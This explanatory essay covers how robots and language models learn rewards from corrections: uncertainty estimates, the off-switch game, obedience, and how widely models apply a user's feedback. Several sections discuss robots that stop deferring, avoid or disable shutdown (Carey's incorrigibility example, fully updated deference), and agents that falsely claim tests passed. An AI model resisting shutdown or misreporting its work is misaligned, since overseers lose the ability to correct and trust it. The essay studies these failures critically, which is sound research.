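To plan cautiously, a robot needs some measure of its uncertainty. Losey and O'Malley get one from a *Kalman filter*, a method that engineers use to track a changing quantity from noisy measurements. It replaces the step size $\alpha$ in the ordinary update rule with a matrix $K$, and also updates the covariance $P$, which records how uncertain each weight is and how the uncertainties are related:

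$$\hat w_{\text{new}} = \hat w_{\text{old}} + K\,\Delta\phi, \qquad P_{\text{new}} = (I - KH)(P + M),$$

$$K = (P+M)H^\top\bigl[H(P+M)H^\top + N\bigr]^{-1}.$$

$H$ measures how much the best path's features would change if the weights changed slightly. $N$ is the noise in the corrections, and $M$ allows for drift in what the person wants.

With one feature, $P = H = N = 1$ and $M = 0$, one correction gives $K = 0.5$ and halves the variance to 0.5. But if the laptop is so far away that no plausible weight on it would change the path, $H = 0$ and the correction leaves the robot's uncertainty about that weight unchanged.

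The formula for $P$ doesn't include the correction itself. Losey and O'Malley use this to predict how much the robot would learn in a room before anyone corrects it there. It also means that a push that contradicts the current estimate reduces the robot's uncertainty as much as one that confirms it, which is worrying if the robot lacks the relevant feature.

After the person stops correcting it, the robot considers its best estimate of the weights and those one standard deviation away in each direction, which gives nine candidates when there are four features. Ideally, it would choose the path whose lowest score across these candidates is highest. This is hard to compute for a real arm, so Losey and O'Malley instead find the best achievable score under each candidate, pick the candidate for which this score is lowest, and plan for that reward alone.

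The shortcut can produce a different path from the one with the best worst case. If the coffee example had a fourth path that scored −4 under "laptop only", 3 under "person only" and −0.5 under "both", the best achievable scores would become 3, 3 and 0.5. The shortcut would then plan for "both" and take the close path, although the middle path would still have the best worst case.

In the laptop-and-table example, the cautious arm avoided the table, and an arm with little uncertainty behaved almost like an ordinary one. Across 48 simulated rooms, with users whose corrections were deliberately biased, the Kalman filter learned faster than the point-estimate rule and had lower regret. That comparison of learning rules did not test the cautious planning.

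### Treating a reward as evidence from one place

Inverse Reward Design starts with a reward that a designer has written by hand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume she chose it because it produced good behaviour in the environment she had in mind, so it says little about anything that environment lacked. If $\tilde\phi$ stands for the average features of the behaviour that her reward $\tilde w$ produces there, the posterior over the true weights is

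$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \;\propto\; \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w),$$

where $Z(w)$ corrects for how well $w$ would have scored the alternatives. In one approximation, the robot in effect pretends that it has seen $\beta$ demonstrations with features $\tilde\phi$ and infers the reward from those.

Inverse Reward Design describes experiments in Lavaland, a grid world where a robot has to reach a target and should prefer dirt to grass. The training maps had no lava, but lava covered 5% of the test maps. A robot that took its written reward literally often drove through the lava. A second robot considered many rewards that would have produced the same training behaviour, including some that penalise lava, and planned for the worst of them. It entered lava less often, even when it had no feature for lava and saw only 50 raw measurements of each square. All the methods did worse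 when the designer defined her reward on the output of a terrain classifier, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

Taking the worst reward at each step was more reliable than taking one worst reward for the whole route, because the robot had only a limited sample of possible rewards. With one reward for the whole route, that reward had to be suitably pessimistic about every kind of terrain. Choosing at each step let different samples cover different terrains.

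The same reasoning applies to a reward learned from three pushes at one table. If a high chair appears in the room, the pushes give the robot no evidence about how close to it the robot may carry the coffee, so many weights on that distance should remain plausible. But this works only if the prior includes suitable rewards and the robot's measurements can distinguish the high chair. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that worst-case planning avoids new things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold.

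### When the posterior is already too narrow

Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on a factory problem where leaving an old machine alone had an uncertain cost, with a small chance that it was very high. The policy planned for the average case never replaced any parts. The policy planned for the worst 1% of cases always replaced them at the oldest stage and sometimes earlier. Settings in between slightly lowered average performance but greatly improved results in the worst cases.

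In a grid world with red and white squares, one demonstration stayed on white but didn't show how bad red was. The most cautious version of BROIL took a short cut through one red square, because white might be bad too and the short cut meant fewer steps. When risk was measured relative to the demonstrator, the most cautious version avoided red entirely. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, a 2021 extension of the method, explains that this second approach imitates the demonstrator where the posterior leaves the reward uncertain, but can depart from her where there is little uncertainty.

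BROIL outperformed two older methods in the grid world, but the researchers scored each method on rewards drawn from BROIL's own posterior. The experiment gives good evidence that BROIL handles a given posterior well, but it doesn't test whether the posterior is right.

Suppose the coffee robot has overfitted and now assigns 98% probability to "laptop only" and 1% to each of the other two rewards. The close path's average rises to about 2.9, and even its worst 40% of cases average 2.8, so both rules now choose it. Strict worst-case planning still protects the person, as long as "person only" stays on the list. But it weighs every other unlikely reward just as heavily, including one under which any movement of the cup is terrible. A robot planning for that reward would never bring the coffee.

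Permanent caution might also be very wasteful in a far more capable system. Armstrong proposed that an AI should keep allowing for values people may not have stated, and Wei Dai objected that it could waste enormous resources on values people don't hold. Armstrong replied that this loss may be acceptable if maximising a single wrong reward function would probably be worse. Dai also argued that such a system might resist shutdown, in which case its safety would depend mostly on a solution to that problem.

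### Ensembles and reference policies

A large neural network has too many weights for computing an exact posterior to be practical. A substitute that needs less computation is an *ensemble*, a set of reward models trained from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. The robot treats disagreement among the models as uncertainty. It can then maximise their lowest score, or their average score minus a penalty for disagreement.

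Using several reward models helps with errors that differ from model to model, but the models may all share an error if they learned from the same corrections. For example, if every push moved the cup away from both the laptop and the person, ten models may all reward distance from the laptop, even if the pushes were meant to keep the cup away from the person. Suppose each model's error has a shared part with variance 4 and an independent part with variance 1. Averaging ten models leaves an error variance of $4 + 1/10 = 4.1$, so the typical error is about 2. The models differ from one another by only about 1, so their disagreement understates the error, and adding more models won't fix this.

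Another approach is to penalise the robot for departing from a reference policy $\pi_0$, a familiar way of doing the task. Developers often do this when they train language models on learned rewards. The system maximises the average learned reward minus $\tau$ times its KL divergence from the reference, and the best policy is

$$\pi(\xi) \;\propto\; \pi_0(\xi)\, e^{\hat r(\xi)/\tau}.$$

In the earlier example, the learned reward was 1 for the wide path, 0 for the middle path and 2 for the path across the person's lap, whose true reward was −9. Suppose the reference policy takes these paths 50%, 49.9% and 0.1% of the time. The robot then crosses her lap 0.4% of the time with a penalty weight of $\tau = 1$, 23% with $\tau = 0.2$ and 98% with $\tau = 0.1$. If the learned reward for the lap path were 20, the robot would cross her lap almost every time even with $\tau = 1$. The penalty therefore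 protects only against errors up to a certain size, and a strong penalty also preserves the reference policy's faults.

Recent work suggests that neither approach has settled the problem. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025) proposed a reward repair method that uses a reference policy only for comparison, so the robot needn't stay close to it. Tian and colleagues (2026) objected to relying on a reward model's uncertainty, and their objection also applies to an ensemble trained only on successes.

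### Deferring to someone who can switch the robot off

A robot can avoid some of these problems by letting its owner decide. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for its owner to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting is worth $6 - 8 = -2$ on average, and stopping is worth 0. If she knows which case is true, she allows the action only when it is good, so deferring to her is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ on average. The robot therefore gains from letting her control the switch, even though its only objective is to maximise her reward.

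When the robot assigns a probability of 0.99 to the action being good, the expected reward is 9.7 for acting and 9.9 for deferring. The advantage of deferring has shrunk to 0.2, so if asking reduces the reward by 0.5, the robot acts. It acts even if the action's true reward is −20, because it decides using its estimated probability. With these numbers, it stops asking once that probability exceeds 0.975.

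An overfitted posterior can cross that line without good reason. Suppose a push has $w \cdot \Delta\phi = 1$ under rewards that make the action good and −1 under rewards that make it bad. With $\beta = 2$, each push multiplies the odds that the action is good by $\sigma(2)/\sigma(-2) = e^2$, or about 7.4. One push raises the probability from 60% to 92%, and the robot still asks. Two pushes raise it to 98.8%, and the robot acts. If the second push only completed the correction begun by the first, the robot stopped asking because it counted one correction twice.

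Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person if asking is free. When people make mistakes, the robot has to weigh its own uncertainty against theirs. If its belief about the action's worth $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the gain from deferring is

$$\Delta = s^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] \;-\; |\mu|\,P(\text{she overrules its best guess}),$$

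where $\pi(U)$ is the chance that she allows the action and $\pi'(U)$ is how fast that chance rises with $U$. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't. But an overconfident robot would reason about its owner in the same way. In the 0.99 example, a 5% chance that she makes the wrong choice reduces the value of deferring to about 9.4, so the robot would act even if asking were free.

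*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) obtains a similar result when the robot must estimate the person's preferences from her signals. If she is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper therefore advises against building AI systems on learning methods that don't account for uncertainty.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from, so a designer shouldn't add as much uncertainty as possible.

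### Missing features, surplus features and obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a longer interaction, in which a person gives an order at every step and the robot may follow it or do what it thinks she would prefer. If she sometimes errs and the robot's model is right, the robot can do better on average than one that always obeys.

If the robot lacks a feature its owner cares about, it disobeys her more than it should and can do worse than an obedient robot. Suppose it can take three paths, each farther than the last from both the laptop and the person. The owner orders the middle path because it avoids a lamp, but the robot has no feature for the lamp. No weights on the two distances make that path the single best choice, so the robot treats her order as a mistake.

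Surplus features instead made the robot in their simulations more obedient, and it still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of too many features. This seems to conflict with the evidence that irrelevant features encourage overfitting, but in these simulations the person keeps giving orders and the robot keeps learning from them. A robot that has thirty features and has been pushed only three times gets no further corrections when it works alone in a new room.

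Maximum likelihood breaks down with a few corrections because the weights grow without limit, but its tendency to overfit a single input also makes the robot obedient while a person is there to give orders. If the designer caps the weights at a large enough value, the robot follows any first order that would be the best choice under some reward function. No other learner of this type is more obedient to a first order.

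Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to detect that its reward function is missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period (ten orders in their experiment) and fits a separate reward to each order. If those rewards often fail to reproduce the orders, the robot is probably missing a feature and should keep obeying. This test improved results when features were missing and didn't worsen them otherwise.

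### When the error is in the model itself

Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that such guarantees fail when they are most needed. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to maximise a reward that only the person knows.

In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the robot assigns the risky action a value of 2 or 54. A robot with the error always takes the risky action, whatever the person orders. She therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases, or 2.5 on average, and no strategy of hers makes the game worth playing. Giving her a shutdown command doesn't help, because obeying it never scores higher under the faulty robot's reward function.

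In this example, the robot is uncertain between only two possibilities, and both favour the risky action. If it must obey the shutdown command, the person can shut down the faulty version and gain 0.9 on average. But the robot may still avoid situations where she can give the command. Rewarding it for shutting down can make it shut down when it is working properly. Giving it exactly the reward it would lose by shutting down fails if avoiding the button brings even a slight benefit.

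Carey also shows how a robot could pass Milli and colleagues' test and still be dangerous. If the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same, the robot predicts every order correctly but always performs the bad action. He prefers a small, separately verified shutdown module, together with a learner that has no incentive to remove it. He thinks this could probably fit within CIRL, so he objects to relying on uncertainty alone.

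In later work, the guarantees also depend on strong conditions. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent shuts down appropriately under conditions that include the agent knowing what the person has observed and the person never requesting an unnecessary shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a negative result for agents that simply maximise expected reward under their beliefs, in a setting where some catastrophic states have a positive reward.

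### Fully updated deference

Even a robot with a sensible starting posterior may not stay uncertain. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out an objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A robot that defers because people know more about its goal could instead avoid being switched off, learn everything it can from watching them, and then pursue the goal itself.

In the example where deferring is worth 6, its value drops to 5.3 if the person makes the wrong choice 5% of the time. If the robot could disable the switch, find out for certain whether the action is good and then decide, it would expect 6. The off-switch paper also acknowledges this possibility, though its basic game makes the person's decision the robot's only source of information.

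If the robot learned the right reward, this might do little harm, but even with all the evidence it could learn a wrong one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Asking people would help it, but no answer about colour would make it stop making paperclips.

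Making the true reward impossible to learn from people's behaviour doesn't help. If their behaviour carries no information about the reward, the robot has no reason to think they would choose better than it would, so it has no reason to defer to them.

Defenders of reward uncertainty blame a bad prior or a bad model of people, and reply that a robot with good ones would eventually be right to stop deferring. Some also think it is unreasonable to expect a rational agent to keep letting people change its mind forever. Critics answer that deference was supposed to be a safeguard in case the prior was bad. Both sides largely agree about when the method fails, but disagree about whether designers can avoid those cases. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* suggests that the robot should treat its whole formula for learning from people as possibly wrong, in a way that isn't just another uncertainty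 to average over, but doesn't offer a formal way to do this.

The coffee arm can't disable its switch, but it can stop asking and dismiss a person's push as clumsiness. If it is 99% sure that an action is good, one push against the action that is as informative as the earlier ones lowers its confidence to 93%. That drop makes asking worthwhile again, provided that the arm yields to the push and learns from it. If the arm had given the right reward a probability of zero, no number of pushes could raise it.

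## How far should a language model extend a single correction?

A user asks a language model to draft an email postponing a meeting. The model writes four paragraphs, and she replies, "Be more concise." She wants shorter emails from now on. The model could apply her correction too narrowly, shortening this draft but writing four paragraphs again tomorrow. It could also *overgeneralise*, which means applying a correction in situations for which the person did not intend it. For example, if it shortens every answer, it might only say "no" when she asks whether she can clean the bathroom with bleach and ammonia, without mentioning that the mixture produces toxic gas.

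### A sentence instead of a push

When someone pushes the coffee arm, the arm has to infer which feature she cares about. "Be more concise" names the feature, length, and the direction of the change, but leaves open where the change applies. One way to write the new reward for answering a request $x$ with $y$ is

$$R(x,y) = R_0(x,y) - c\,s(x)\,\ell(y).$$

Here $R_0$ is the reward before the correction, $\ell(y)$ is the answer's length, and $c$ is how much she minds length. The correction's *scope*, $s(x)$, is 1 for the requests it covers and 0 for all others. A correction to one email is direct evidence about $s$ only for that email, so for all other requests $s$ depends on the learner's prior.

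A language model has a much better prior than the arm, because it has learned from text how people write to colleagues and why cleaning products carry warnings. It can also represent almost any scope someone could put into words, so missing features are probably less of a problem. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) argues that a numerical score captures far less than a sentence of criticism, and that language models already understand such sentences implicitly. But *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained on full critiques may learn to follow them indiscriminately, including wrong ones.

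The lesson also takes a different form. A developer can train the model on the correction or save a written rule and add it to later prompts. Training changes the network's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, none of which stands for a feature as the arm's weights do. Neither form normally includes a probability for each possible scope, so both resemble a point estimate.

As with the arm, the first correction fits more than one reading. Suppose the prior probabilities for its scope are 30% for "this email only", 50% for "her emails" and 20% for "every answer". All three scopes make her first correction equally likely, so it leaves these probabilities unchanged. Suppose the next email is also long, and the probability that she complains is 0.1 under "this email only" and 0.8 under each of the other two. A second complaint would change the probabilities to about 5%, 68% and 27%.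 "This email only" is now unlikely, but "her emails" is still 2.5 times as probable as "every answer". More complaints about her emails wouldn't change that ratio, because both scopes make them equally likely.

Suppose she reads a long answer about bleach and doesn't object. If she would stay silent 40% of the time under "every answer" and always under the other two, the probabilities become 6%, 81% and 13%. Silence about one answer outside her email is more useful for finding the upper limit of the scope than any number of complaints about her email. As with the arm, her silence is evidence only if she was paying attention.

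### The first measurements

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, appear to have been the first to measure this kind of overgeneralisation systematically. They collected 100 pieces of feedback, half from the researchers and half from GPT-4, and designed each to apply only in some contexts. Their method, C3PO, turns each piece into training data by sorting prompts into three groups. For feedback about Python coding questions, the groups look like this:

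- **In scope:** a request to write a basic queue in Python.
- **Near scope:** a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing, which mentions Python but doesn't ask for code.
- **Out of scope:** a question about when the Haitian revolution began.

GPT-4 writes the first two groups, and the third comes from an existing collection of prompts. For "be more concise", an in-scope prompt might ask for an email to a landlord, and a near-scope prompt might ask how to recognise a fraudulent email. Without the near-scope group, a model could learn to shorten its answer to any prompt that contains the word "email".

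For each in-scope prompt, the model writes an answer and then revises it to follow the feedback. Training teaches it to prefer the revision. For the other prompts, training teaches it to reproduce its original answers. The combined objective is

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}}(\text{in scope}) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{out of scope}) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{near scope}).$$

DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains a model on preferences without building a separate reward model. It defines an answer's reward as the logarithm of how much more likely the new model is to give that answer than the old model is, then fits the preferences with the same logistic formula that links a push to a reward. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, here means imitating the old answers. The last two terms serve a similar purpose to the penalties in reward repair that preserve an existing reward where it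 already agrees with the person.

Stephan and colleagues also work out what the first term would teach on its own. Let $\pi^-$ be the original model's distribution over answers and $\pi^+$ its distribution after it revises them. If $\tau$ sets how strongly training pulls the model back towards the original, the best policy for an in-scope prompt is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi^-(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi^+(y \mid x)}{\pi^-(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\tau}.$$

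Suppose the original model writes short emails 20% of the time and revised emails are short 80% of the time. Training then produces short emails 80% of the time with $\tau = 1$, 50% with $\tau = 2$ and 98% with $\tau = 0.5$. The formula describes only prompts in the training data. The same change to the weights may also affect an answer about bleach, depending on how the network generalises, so C3PO needs the other two terms.

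The researchers held out 20% of the prompts in each category for testing. They scored 14 pieces of feedback with simple rules, such as counting words, and used GPT-4 for the rest. In the table, the second column shows how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied, and the third shows how much the model's behaviour changed where the feedback didn't apply. The overall score is the average of the second column and one minus the third.

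| Method | Improvement in scope | Change elsewhere | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| Same, but reason first about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Train on revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| Same, plus original answers for other prompts | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| DPO alone | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

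A model that ignored the feedback would score about 0.5 overall, so DPO alone was worse than doing nothing. Putting the feedback in the prompt was only slightly better, even with an instruction to use it only where it applied. C3PO's added constraints also improved behaviour in scope, from 0.326 with DPO alone to 0.563. But a stricter constraint, which required the new model to match the old one's probabilities for every word, made the new model follow the feedback much less.

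The tests used Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, and GPT-4 chose which prompts counted as relevant in both training and testing. C3PO's score therefore measures how well a model learned the scope GPT-4 set, which may differ from the scope the user intended. The example feedback in Stephan and colleagues' paper also states its own context, such as emails to one's boss. With feedback that gives no context, such as "Be more concise", GPT-4 would have to guess the scope before C3PO could train a model on it.

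### Newer models still apply preferences too widely

Most later work tests assistants that store preferences as text and retrieve them. *OP-Bench* (2026) measured how often stored memories led to irrelevant, repetitive or flattering answers. Adding memory lowered the models' scores by 26.2% to 61.1%, and more complex memory systems tended to do worse. With GPT-4o-mini, simple retrieval lowered the score by 32.7%, while MemU, which also summarises memories, lowered it by 51.3%.

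*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,227 pairs of situations. The two situations in each pair share a stored preference and a request, but the circumstances make the preference appropriate in only one. The models first chose among four ready-made replies, then wrote their own.

The models were better at choosing replies than writing them. They chose appropriate replies for both situations in 23.6% to 66.4% of pairs, but wrote appropriate replies for both in only 3.6% to 18.3%. When writing, they used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs. These figures exclude pairs where a model hedged by offering one reply for each possibility. The pattern was almost the same for pairs where the model had chosen the right replies, so misunderstanding when the preference applied can't fully explain the failure.

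In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee is at a market with barely enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the right ready-made reply, but when it wrote its own, it told the user to skip the urn and find another shop later. The benchmark counts this as a failure, although someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might agree with the advice. Some failures may therefore be disagreements about how far a preference extends, and a language model wrote the situations. Still, two people who independently judged 200 revised pairs agreed 99.25% of the time on whether the preference applied.

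An option between using a preference and ignoring it is sometimes useful. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) adds one, in which the preference supports an answer without dominating it. This option would suit the question about bleach, where the model could drop the pleasantries but keep every warning.

### Storing a correction with its scope

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, try to record a correction's scope when someone makes it. TellOnce adds a layer to a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs programs) without changing the model's weights. For each correction that should last, it saves the requested behaviour, its scope, conditions and exceptions, and the user's own words. Later corrections can revise the same rule, so contradictory rules don't accumulate.

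Suppose TellOnce has a rule that emails should be short, and the user says "be detailed this time". TellOnce follows the new instruction for this email and keeps the rule. If the user says "from now on, be more detailed", it changes the rule. If it can't tell what a correction covers, it looks for up to five relevant excerpts from the same session and tries once more. If the scope is still unclear, it creates no lasting rule. "Be more concise" might therefore affect only the current email. That would be too narrow, but it wouldn't harm the answer about bleach.

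Before each task in TellOnce, a language model selects the rules that seem to apply and gives them to the agent. Where possible, TellOnce also prepares a check and can have the agent revise its work if the check fails. A program can enforce a word limit that applies everywhere, but "short emails only" has a condition, so another language model has to judge it. If TellOnce can't build a reliable check for a clear rule, it still gives the agent the rule as guidance.

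Checks matter because agents often fail to follow rules in their prompt. In a preliminary test based on one person's coding sessions, six models passed 31.6% of preference checks without any rules, 54.0% with the relevant rules in the prompt, and 70.1% when each rule also specified when it applied and how to check it.

In the main experiments, simulated users corrected agents during learning tasks, and the agents then did new tasks without further corrections. ClawArena involves files that change over time, and the tasks from MemoryArena involve travel planning. The violation rate is the percentage of questions where the agent broke at least one applicable preference, and task scores measure whether it completed the work correctly. Among the rival memory systems, PGMem had the lowest violation rate.

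| Benchmark and model | Violations: no memory | Violations: PGMem | Violations: TellOnce | Task score: no memory | Task score: TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 73.6 | 34.7 | 77.4 | 77.2 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 81.5 | 39.2 | 77.8 | 78.5 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 88.1 | 68.8 | 74.0 | 72.9 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 36.5 | 13.6 | 57.5 | 56.3 |
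| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 15.6 | 12.6 | 93.3 | 91.7 |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 32.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 | 53.4 |

The task scores suggest that TellOnce did little damage to the agents' other work, but they are weak evidence about overgeneralisation. The violation rate counts only failures to follow preferences that apply, so an agent that also followed them where they didn't apply would mostly go undetected unless it got the task wrong.

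Separate tests of the components are more informative. On 192 instructions with known scopes, the system rejected all 48 that concerned only the current task and deferred all 24 that didn't make clear when they should apply. It admitted 113 of the 120 that should last, but two independent model judges agreed that it had preserved the full meaning of only 105. Claude Haiku 4.5 deferred only 18 of the 24 unclear instructions when given the same job.

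Choosing the right rules also gets harder as corrections add more of them. With 47 rules in the library, 84.8% of those selected for a task were relevant, compared with 70.2% when there were 497.

Almost all of this evidence depends on language models' judgments. In the main experiments, GPT-6 Luna played the users, wrote the rules, checked the agents' work and scored the violations. It didn't see the users' hidden profiles when it wrote the rules, but if it tends to misread "be more concise" in a particular way, the same misreading could affect both the rule and the score. In a comparison with corrections from five real people, the simulator predicted well when someone would object, but identified the preference behind the objection only 66.8% of the time.

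### A critic that decides when to ask again

Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, present CLIPR, a system that learns a short numbered list of rules by talking with the user. It compares example tasks with what the user has said, and if the options differ in a way the user hasn't addressed, it asks about that difference. It then writes the rules and uses them to choose among fixed options, such as which drink to bring with a sandwich.

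A component called the critic then watches how often the user accepts those choices. After two batches of decisions, it considers stepping in only when accuracy in the latest batch is unusually low:

$$\mu - \text{accuracy} > \alpha\,\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of accuracy so far. With a mean of 85%, a standard deviation of 8% and $\alpha = 1.5$, the threshold is 73%. The critic would tolerate two mistakes in a batch of ten but respond to three. It first looks only at the accuracy and decides whether to examine the mistakes, then whether to ask the user a question, then whether her answer calls for a new rule. Even then, CLIPR keeps the new rules only if they do at least as well as the old ones on the decisions made under the latest rules.

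Averaged over four language models, CLIPR chose the preferred option 83.3%, 47.8% and 67.1% of the time on three sets of household tasks. GATE, which asks similar questions but keeps the raw conversation instead of rules, chose it 64.0%, 33.8% and 60.3% of the time. In a study with 30 people, CLIPR was right 84.0% of the time on familiar kinds of task and GATE 69.5%. On unfamiliar kinds, CLIPR scored 87.3% and GATE 85.3%, so the rules mostly still worked, but their advantage over the raw conversation nearly disappeared.

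The researchers also had a simulated user deliberately mislead the critic. CLIPR accepted 8 of the 33 revisions proposed in this test. The final comparison raised average accuracy by 6.0, 1.8 and 11.1 percentage points on the three sets of tasks, relative to accepting revisions without it.

For the email user, this comparison has the same weakness as testing the coffee arm on pushes from one table. If all the past decisions were about emails, "keep emails short" and "keep every answer short" would score equally well, and CLIPR would accept either. It could reject the broad rule only if its record included a long answer she had accepted outside email. The critic would also ask about the rule only after several bad choices, a delay that is reasonable for sandwiches but too long when bleach is involved. CLIPR needs the user to accept or reject every decision, and it assumes that her preferences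 stay stable. Hyk and Saisubramanian leave more complex conditional preferences to future work.

### Corrections that should apply everywhere

Developers correct models too, and some of their corrections should have no exceptions. In *MiRL*, Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) train a command-line agent to stop making its most common mistakes. The corrections come from other language models. One flags bad steps and then, acting as a teacher, replaces each with a better step so that the task can continue. Claude Opus 5 groups the flagged steps by type of error.

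The instructions for this grouping set two tests. An agent that learned to avoid the error on half the examples should also avoid it on the other half, and the error should be common enough to be worth fixing. "Runs a tool on input it cannot accept" fails the first test because each tool requires different knowledge. Using one particular command on the wrong kind of key fails the second because it almost never happens. Repeating a command that just failed, without changing anything, passes both.

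For MiRL, a category is too broad if learning from some of its examples doesn't help with the rest. In the email example, "be more concise" is too broad in a different sense, when the lesson transfers easily to answers that should stay long. The two tests therefore identify useful lessons but not their exceptions. MiRL doesn't need exceptions for an error such as falsely claiming that a test has passed, because that is wrong in any task.

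The researchers found that eight recurring types of mistake accounted for 52.1% of 12,746 bad steps. They then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from points just before it had made these mistakes. The model got a reward only if it both completed the task and avoided the mistake in the next five steps.

On new examples, the trained model repeated the four measured mistakes 43% to 57% less often on average, depending on which model judged it. False claims about tests fell from 26.7% to 8.1% when scored by the judge used in training, and from 29.8% to 11.7% when scored by another. The trained model also scored 51.8% on one benchmark of command-line tasks, compared with 47.4% for TMax-4B, which was trained from the same base model but only on whether tasks succeeded. The two did about the same on a harder benchmark, where the trained model scored 21.3% and TMax-4B scored 20.6%.

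Training can change behaviour that nobody was trying to change. For example, TMax-4B printed binary files as text on 21.9% of the relevant examples, up from 4.1% before training, while the MiRL model stayed at about 5%. But MiRL specifically trained against printing binary files, so this comparison doesn't show that it leaves other behaviour unchanged. The benchmark scores suggest that MiRL didn't make the agent worse at command-line work in general, though they come from a single training run and don't cover anything like emails or safety advice.

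### Written rules or changed weights

A user can read a written rule, see that it is wrong, and fix it. Hyk and Saisubramanian print part of a conversation next to the rules CLIPR generated from it, and the rules differ from what the person said in at least two places. The person wanted cold drinks with a meal, but the rule requires all drinks to be cold. The person also wanted to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, but the rule says "after lunch". Anyone who compares the rules with the conversation can spot these errors, whereas the same errors in a network's weights might appear only when someone asked for hot tea.

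In their study, 96.7% of participants agreed that the rules accurately represented their preferences. That is encouraging, but people may approve a rule while thinking only of the cases that prompted it. The email user could read "keep answers concise", remember the four paragraphs about a meeting, and approve it. PairPref also shows that a rule's wording alone doesn't determine what a model does, because models often apply a preference even where they seem able to identify it as irrelevant.

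Writing rules down doesn't prevent overfitting either. In *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026), a language model wrote rules for finding names, dates and other details in legal documents, then patched them after seeing mistakes. On details with a regular format, such as dates, patching lowered accuracy (the F1 score) from 74.2 to 63.2 because the patches fitted the mistakes the model had seen, much like the cleaning robot's separate rules for vases of each colour. When the researchers accepted only patches that passed a test on documents kept aside, accuracy rose to 83.5. The email user has supplied one sentence, far less than the 1,000 labelled passages the researchers had to learn from and test on.

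When a correction changes the model's weights, nobody has to select the right rule for each task or remind the model to follow it. The weights can also hold a correction that is hard to put into words. But the model may then write short emails even when someone asks for detail, and a developer can find side effects only by testing for them. C3PO makes this somewhat easier because it stores each correction in a small separate set of weights that a developer can add to the model. Stephan and colleagues combined ten pairs of these sets with almost no loss, so it should be possible to remove one. However, ten pairs are far fewer than the hundreds of corrections a user might make.

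Whether to change the model's weights or give it a written rule probably depends on what the correction is about. Changing the weights makes sense for a false claim about a test, which is wrong in any context and common enough to provide plenty of examples. A preference about emails has exceptions and may change next month, so a written rule with a stated scope seems better, preferably with checks that the model follows it within that scope and doesn't apply it elsewhere.

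She didn't say how widely the correction should apply, and neither form of storage can fill that in. The model could ask, "Just emails, or everything?" Her answer would distinguish between two readings that more emails never could. But if she answers "everything", she is probably still not thinking of bleach, so she may not mean the correction to apply there.
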